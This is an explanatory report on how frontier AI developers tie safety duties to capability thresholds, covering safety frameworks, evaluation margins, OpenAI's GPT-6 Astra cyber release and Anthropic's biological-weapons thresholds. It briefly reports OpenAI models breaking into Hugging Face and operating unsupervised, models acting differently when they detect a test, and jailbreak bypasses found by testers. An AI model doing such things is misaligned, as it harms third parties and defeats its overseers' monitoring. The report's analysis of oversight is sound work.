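# How new generations of frontier AI change developers' safety duties

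## How developers came to tie safety duties to capability

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models, and each generation can do things the last could not. Most new abilities are useful, but some are also dangerous, often for the same reason. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair it and the people who break into it. Since 2023 the leading developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangers a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Developers have also proposed rules for the whole industry, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have started to write parts of these frameworks into law.

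The underlying idea is that a developer's duties should grow with what its models can do. Most of the difficulty is in discovering a new model's capabilities early enough to act on them.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose the word "could" because many precautions have to come before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. As a rough first marker, they suggested training computation of around 10^26 arithmetic operations, but warned that better data and algorithms can produce the same ability with less. They left out narrow systems, such as programs for designing toxic molecules, because the makers can foresee the harm and more targeted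 rules can deal with it.

### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these systems in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without its developer's safeguards.

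In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards it for completing them. People judge some of the results, but a computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can train models on very large numbers of tasks. Many current models also learn to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. Monitorability is how reliably an overseer can detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

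The developer then combines the model with tools, filters and other software and puts it to use. Public release is one form of use. Another is internal deployment, which means use by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not a release follows. Bengio and colleagues list internally deployed systems among the areas the public and policymakers know least about. A duty that began on release day would not cover anything the model did before then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, accordingly describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it goes to outside users.

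### Why a new generation can surprise its makers

A model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power, parameters and data, but its new abilities are much harder to foresee. Anderljung and colleagues note that several language models, as they grew, quite suddenly became able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi.

Researchers dispute how sudden such gains are, and part of the effect may come from how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has to get every one right. If its reliability on each step rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 11 to 60 per cent (0.8 to the power 10, and 0.95 to the power 10). Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump when only the whole task is scored. The jump still matters for a developer's duties,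 because a break-in or a laboratory procedure also consists of many steps that all have to work, and the harm comes from the completed task.

A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. Customers train it further on their own data. Users find better ways to prompt it, and an early one was telling it to reason step by step. Tools such as a search engine or a calculator let it do more. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 gains were coming increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is used. A developer that tracked only the size of its pretraining runs would therefore miss much of the growth. Nobody can test every task a general-purpose model might perform, because the list is endless.

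### From a proposal to company policy

Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that these surprises were a reason for regulation. They added that users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, and that models spread. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The group proposed that developers assess a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outside experts examine it, decide whether and how to release it based on the assessed risk, and repeat the process when new information came in. They thought self-regulation was a useful first step but unlikely to be enough.

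Companies took that first step within months. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the original policy as a ladder: each level of capability had matching protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level (a promise it dropped in February 2026). OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

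Governments then began to expect the industry to do what a few firms were already doing. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The signatories agreed to specify the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated frameworks, though most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary.

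Conditional promises caught on because they partly avoid what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, names capability thresholds and if-then commitments among the practical ways to reduce severe failures. He also calls the world's risk management frameworks immature, with few quantitative benchmarks.

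### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes such a commitment.

OpenAI's "High" capability threshold is based on the risk that a person with basic technical training could use a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A model reaches the threshold when it gives such a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The difference between what people achieve with a model and what they achieve without it is called uplift. The fixed 2021 baseline matters because, if testers compared each model only with its predecessor, many small increases might never count as a large one.

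The next step is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do the harmful thing or help someone do it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran trials with novices, had the model attempt parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, and too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe. In the public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, although it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Evaluation awareness also complicates testing, because newer models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently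 in the test.

The "then" in an if-then commitment is a set of safeguards. Some protect the model's weights from theft, and others, such as filters that block dangerous requests, limit what users can get from the model. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the "High" capability level. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, because a model that dangerous could do harm before its release.

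*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out the level of assurance required, which makes the framework less of a commitment. The objection has force, because a company that promises "sufficient" protection can decide for itself what counts as sufficient. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces fixed lists of future controls, which the company found too rigid, with a demand for strong arguments that the risk is contained. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what makes a good argument.

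So far, the developer has always been the one to decide whether the "if" has come true. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when their case rests largely on the claim that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

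GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model from February 2026, led to a dispute over when such duties apply. It was the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. Outside safety experts claimed that OpenAI therefore owed extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developer's intentions. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) returned to the dispute in July, after OpenAI models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Whichever side was right in February, OpenAI was interpreting a condition for safeguards that it would have had to pay for.

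### Why tests need a margin

Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the developer tests for it every six. The ability then grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests (2 to the power 6/4), so a model could pass comfortably in January and be well over the limit by June.

For example, a developer might set its threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If it tests every six months and the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, that length grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests. To be safe until the next test, the developer has to act once a model manages tasks of about 14 hours. If the safeguards then take two more months to build, the length grows by a factor of four over the eight months, so the developer has to act at 10 hours. If it tested every three months and the safeguards took no time to build, it could wait until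 about 24 hours.

The assumed pace matters a good deal. Bengio and colleagues cite an older estimate that the complexity of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of only 1.8 in six months. Real progress is also less steady than the formula implies, since a new model can bring several months' growth at once.

Anthropic's first policy called for a margin that the company found hard to keep, a sixfold "scaling buffer" between current models and a threshold. The buffer referred to the scale of training, so it is not directly comparable with the 2.8 above. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It dropped the fixed number, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support such confident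 predictions. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. Both reasons are fair, but a longer interval calls for a larger margin, and the revised policy relied on informal estimates alone to set it.

The current version narrows the gap by requiring some analysis in response to specific events. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

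### The frameworks side by side

The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on METR's December 2025 review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and any of the three companies may have revised its policy since.

| Framework | Dangers covered | How thresholds work | When the developer would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Each threshold has company plans and, separately, recommendations for the whole industry | Firm promise to delay only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors all have strong safety measures |
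| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attack; AI self-improvement | High requires safeguards before deployment; Critical requires them during development | Conditions for halting both deployment and development |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" mark where a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation | Conditions for halting both deployment and development |
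| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cyber attack; chemical and biological weapons | Critical means that the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | Stops development if it cannot reduce a critical risk |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including weapons and cyber attack; loss of control | Numerical thresholds, with heavy use of benchmarks | Condition for halting deployment; none for development |

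OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would extend its framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. By mid-November it had described new safety reviews, but the April 2025 version of the framework still appeared to be the latest published.

METR compared twelve companies' policies. All of them included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Fewer included the more demanding commitments. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven expressed an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, though a capability threshold means little without such testing. The count of eight policies with conditions for halting development is now out of date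 because it includes Anthropic's policy from before the company made its firmest promises to delay depend on its competitors.

Safety policies that all use capability thresholds can still differ greatly. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found the thresholds ad hoc and thinly justified. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold. The researchers worry that if one company adopts a looser or vaguer threshold, its rivals will come under pressure to do the same, while all of them claim to honour similar commitments.

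Their comparison of cyber attack thresholds supports this. OpenAI defines its High level by what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind asks whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale. The two descriptions cover roughly the same danger, but a model could meet OpenAI's condition without meeting Google DeepMind's. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, and Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, although it still tests for cyber attack ability.

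To make such thresholds comparable, Anterola and colleagues propose translating them into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They calculate this with and without AI assistance, and the difference is the harm the model adds. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts with a 2 per cent chance of success and $5 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $100 million a year. If a model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $300 million, of which the model accounts for $200 million. A further multiplier adjusts for access. It is 1 for a publicly available service, lower where the developer vets its users, and possibly above 1 where anyone can download the weights.

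The method is clearer than the numbers that go into it. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, and a threshold based on that figure would start from about one-thirtieth of the damage. The paper describes its parameter values as illustrative. It concludes that the evidence on biological weapons cannot yet support a number. For automated AI research, it sets expected harm aside and proposes watching for a break in the trend of AI progress.

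Anthropic's experience suggests why developers resist committing to precise figures in advance. The company reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A precise threshold can turn out to be in the wrong place, but outsiders cannot show that a company has crossed a vague one. Anterola and colleagues would accept a common minimum that auditors can check, with each developer free to set a stricter limit.

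## Cyber attack: GPT-6 Astra and limited release

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It was the first model the company had placed at that level. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had become the first OpenAI model to reach High, the level below. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement, but reserved the strongest hacking abilities for users it had vetted.

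### What High and Critical mean

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working means of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system has strong protections against attack.

Under the framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber attacks. The model could do this by automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The concern at this level is that familiar attacks would become cheaper and more frequent.

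A model reaches Critical if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI fears that a single person could then cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

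At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model against theft, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI also promises to help improve cyber defence. At the Critical level, the framework's only requirement is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, which it had not yet done in April 2025.

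The boundary between the levels is less clear than the two definitions suggest. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience* described High as including models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is close to the definition of Critical. The remaining differences are how many systems the model can break, how severe the flaws are, and whether a person has to help.

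OpenAI had expected its models to reach High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported their scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI then began to plan as though each new model could reach High. It had less warning of Critical. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that a few days of internal tests had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

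### The UK's simulated attacks

Much of the public evidence on how fast these abilities are growing comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models from several developers. It uses 95 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for the slightly older GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

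AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a revised estimate from February 2026 of 4.7 months, for growth since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI does not yet know whether a faster trend has begun.

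The February figure is for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it also assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An attacker with money to spend could use more tokens than that.

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and later reported 3.

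If an attack has 32 independent and equally hard steps, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent would double the rate of completed attacks from 30 to 60 per cent.

The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure whether it could have broken in. AISI also notes that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that models face no penalty for setting off alarms.

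AISI attributes growing cyber ability partly to general progress in programming and in working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, models can get better at hacking even when a developer doesn't train them to hack, so the developer has to test every strong general-purpose model for this danger.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are too few to conclude from results of 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 that reliability doubled. A 95 per cent exact interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with a result. For 3 of 10, the lower end is about 7 per cent, because a model with that true rate would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is about 65 per cent, where three or fewer successes would be equally rare. For 6 of 10, the range is about 26 to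 88 per cent, which overlaps widely with the range for 3 of 10.

A direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally reliable and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37 per cent of the time. With 30 successes in 100 attempts for one version and 60 in 100 for the other, the intervals would be about 21 to 40 per cent and 50 to 70 per cent, and the improvement would be clear.

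One genuine completed attack in ten attempts is enough to show that a model has the ability, so small tests like this one suit a threshold based on what a model can do, as OpenAI's is, better than one based on how often it succeeds. They are much better at showing that a model has crossed such a threshold than that it has not, because a model that failed all ten times could still have a true success rate of up to about 31 per cent.

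### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI used several kinds of test to classify Astra. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs, into working exploits. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with an older one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two zero-days.

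Trials against real software are closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the released version. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and has not named the products.

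The security company Irregular, an outside evaluator, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the challenges are a fair sample of their kind, the exact confidence intervals for the success rates are about 32 to 45 per cent and 11 to 20 per cent, which do not overlap. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. However, none of the attacks it observed worked against a target with full hardening, and both models failed all seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

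The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's published trials cover only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results do not supply the missing evidence, although the two companies may define "hardened" differently. On this evidence, OpenAI probably applied the label a little early. An early label causes some delay, but that is better than applying it late and possibly leaving a dangerous model poorly protected.

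### Protecting the weights and pausing work

The first duty was to protect Astra's weights, since a thief could run the model without OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and tightened access to them. It also restricted outgoing network traffic and began monitoring for attempts to copy the weights out.

On 7 August, OpenAI also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further delays. The company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller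 experimental runs were still on hold in September.

Within the company, new versions had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them, and their use was restricted at first before access widened. Automated monitors checked Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could alert staff to stop the work.

It is debatable whether all this amounted to the halt OpenAI had promised. The framework required OpenAI to stop further development until it had specified a Critical standard, but the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and apparently had not done so when Astra came out.

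In OpenAI's defence, it slowed down, strengthened its protections and resumed only when it judged them sufficient, which was the purpose of the rule. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards, and the system card includes a summary. But the published framework still has no Critical standard, so outsiders can read what OpenAI did but can't check it against a standard the company had set in advance.

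### Who gets the full capabilities

The released model has to be useful to millions of people without helping the few who would use it for a serious attack. The worst cases OpenAI considers include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI also considers harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user.

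The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. Other software scans conversations, examines suspicious ones more closely and blocks dangerous answers, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts with a worrying pattern. A separate system checks for signs that Astra is acting outside its instructions, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

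OpenAI needs several layers of safeguards because none is reliable enough alone. On a set of prompts meant to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and this test left out the other layers. With those in place, four outside testing companies found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own testers, who could see Astra's reasoning and the internal safety rules, did find new ones, and the company took steps to counter them.

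Vetted defenders can apply for a more permissive version called Daybreak Blue, which a small group of testers had access to first. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that required building an exploit to prove a flaw was real, while Daybreak Blue completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work.

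Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI expects more of these interruptions at first than it ultimately wants.

### Does a head start help?

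OpenAI used tiered access before Astra. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber that only vetted security companies and researchers could use. The argument for tiered access is that defenders can use a powerful model to find and repair flaws before attackers have one as good. In a small example of this, OpenAI had Astra write reports and repairs for the maintainers of the browser and operating system it had broken into during its evaluation.

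The benefit of a limited release depends on how long the defenders' head start lasts. Suppose a software maker takes one month to fix a flaw and its customers take two more to install the fix. A four-month lead then leaves one month to find the flaw. Defenders who join the programme late, or who cannot update their systems quickly, may gain nothing.

A four-month lead over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is realistic. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that, in AISI's tests on 70 narrow cyber tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier. In early 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If Astra followed the same pattern, an open model would match it on such tasks in about January or February 2027, and no developer could then withdraw the ability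 from general use.

Astra's lead may last longer for two reasons. Open models are further behind on AISI's simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, which is the main concern at the Critical level. AISI also cautions that its comparison cannot predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A delay of several months still helps if defenders use it, but limited release cannot be a permanent solution.

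OpenAI's framework covers part of this problem. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first assess that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A capable open model could therefore both make OpenAI's restrictions less effective and lead OpenAI to loosen them.

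Limited release also does little to prevent common cybercrime. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, acknowledged in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that attackers can do real harm with "capable mid-tier systems". Restrictions on Astra mainly protect hardened targets that weaker models cannot break into.

The other main objection is that OpenAI decides who counts as a defender. It sets the criteria, checks identities, approves applicants and excludes some organisations and countries it considers high-risk. It also sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in who gets access. Governments have asked for restrictions on some releases, but they do not run this programme. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may need the help as much as a large bank but be less able to get through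 the application.

OpenAI's answer is to give more people access. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes the company's April 2026 action plan, which argued for giving more vetted users access instead of a small group of approved organisations. The plan would extend access to federal, state and local government and smaller providers of critical infrastructure. Anthropic favoured tighter limits. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced that security companies would build its models into products their customers already use, which could reach defenders who never apply for access. OpenAI also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*.

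A wider programme gives attackers more accounts to steal or obtain by deception. OpenAI lists compromised trusted users as a threat and requires individual members to turn on extra account security. The right size for the programme therefore depends on how well vetting works, and little is known about that. Anterola and colleagues say that the evidence behind their estimates of expected harm is weakest on how much different forms of access change the harm. OpenAI could help by publishing how many applicants it accepts and refuses, and how many approved accounts it later suspends for misuse.

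## Biological and chemical weapons: acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Nobody can safely test whether an AI model would help someone carry out a biological or chemical attack, so developers rely on indirect evidence, such as exam questions, planning exercises on paper and laboratory trials with harmless materials. This evidence often doesn't establish whether a model has reached a threshold, so developers need a rule for uncertain cases.

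A developer could wait to add safeguards until tests show that a model is dangerous, or follow a stricter rule and add them unless tests rule out the danger. The choice matters only when it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, as has been the case for some Anthropic and OpenAI models since 2025.

### Precaution in 2025

Anthropic applied the stricter rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included filters to block help with weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold requiring ASL-3, but it could no longer clearly rule this out the way it had for earlier models.

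OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risk and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out such help. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks in August 2026, when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

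The argument for this rule is that the possible harm is far larger than the cost of the safeguards. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm H that has probability p, they are worth having whenever p × H is greater than C. If H is 10,000 times C, a probability above 1 in 10,000 is enough. A test that lowered the estimated probability from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would then not change the decision.

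The argument's weakness is that nobody knows H or p precisely. A developer that assumes a large enough harm can justify any restriction, and no realistic test could persuade it to lift the restriction.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1, which covers known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists that developing such a weapon would otherwise require.

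Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) applies both thresholds to a model released under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but fewer restrictions, and only vetted partners can use it.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", partly because it was stronger than earlier models for which Anthropic had not ruled out CB-1. The same reasoning applies to each stronger successor, and Anthropic has not said what evidence would be compelling enough to remove the CB-1 label.

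Anthropic required more evidence to apply the CB-2 label than the CB-1 label. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons, and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. If Anthropic had used the same default for CB-2 as for CB-1, it would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed. It added safeguards against novel weapons anyway, so the difference in labels mattered less than it might have.

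### The evidence on Mythos 5

For CB-1, Anthropic ran three automated tests on a version of the model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests. On virology questions that included images, the model scored 0.56, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.77 and 0.91. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. The model did less well on a test of evading the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders, and did not reach the level Anthropic had set for low concern. Anthropic also relied on the opinions of biology and chemistry experts who had probed the model.

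For CB-2, the strongest evidence came from an exercise in plant protection. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models, and each team had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease using Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were microbiologists with a more general background. Two of the generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

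Six teams are too few to show that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken both of the top two places one time in five by chance (3/6 × 2/5). The result does fit the more worrying possibility that the model removed the specialists' advantage, but no team worked without the model, so the exercise cannot show how large that advantage had been.

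In another exercise, five teams of three worked through catastrophic biological scenarios on paper. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate chemical exercise, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, though these groups were also very small.

Anthropic based its CB-2 decision mainly on two weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced an approach reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, and sometimes carried out a plan after detecting flaws in it. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before release, so it did not know whether they would work.

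### Safeguards and later models

Anthropic guards against CB-1 misuse with classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also controls who can get an exemption from these checks, pays outsiders who find ways around them, looks for signs of misuse, and protects the model weights against theft.

For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers that cover advanced biology research more broadly. When one of them blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at release) answers instead, and the user is told which model answered. Vetted researchers can apply to use Mythos for biology.

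These measures work best against people who use the model through Anthropic. The company admitted that a determined and well-resourced state could have a "significant chance" of obtaining the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. It still judged the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model.

Anthropic reached the same conclusions about later models. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as before. According to its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had meanwhile changed the CB-2 threshold, so the results for Mythos 5 and its successors are not strictly comparable.

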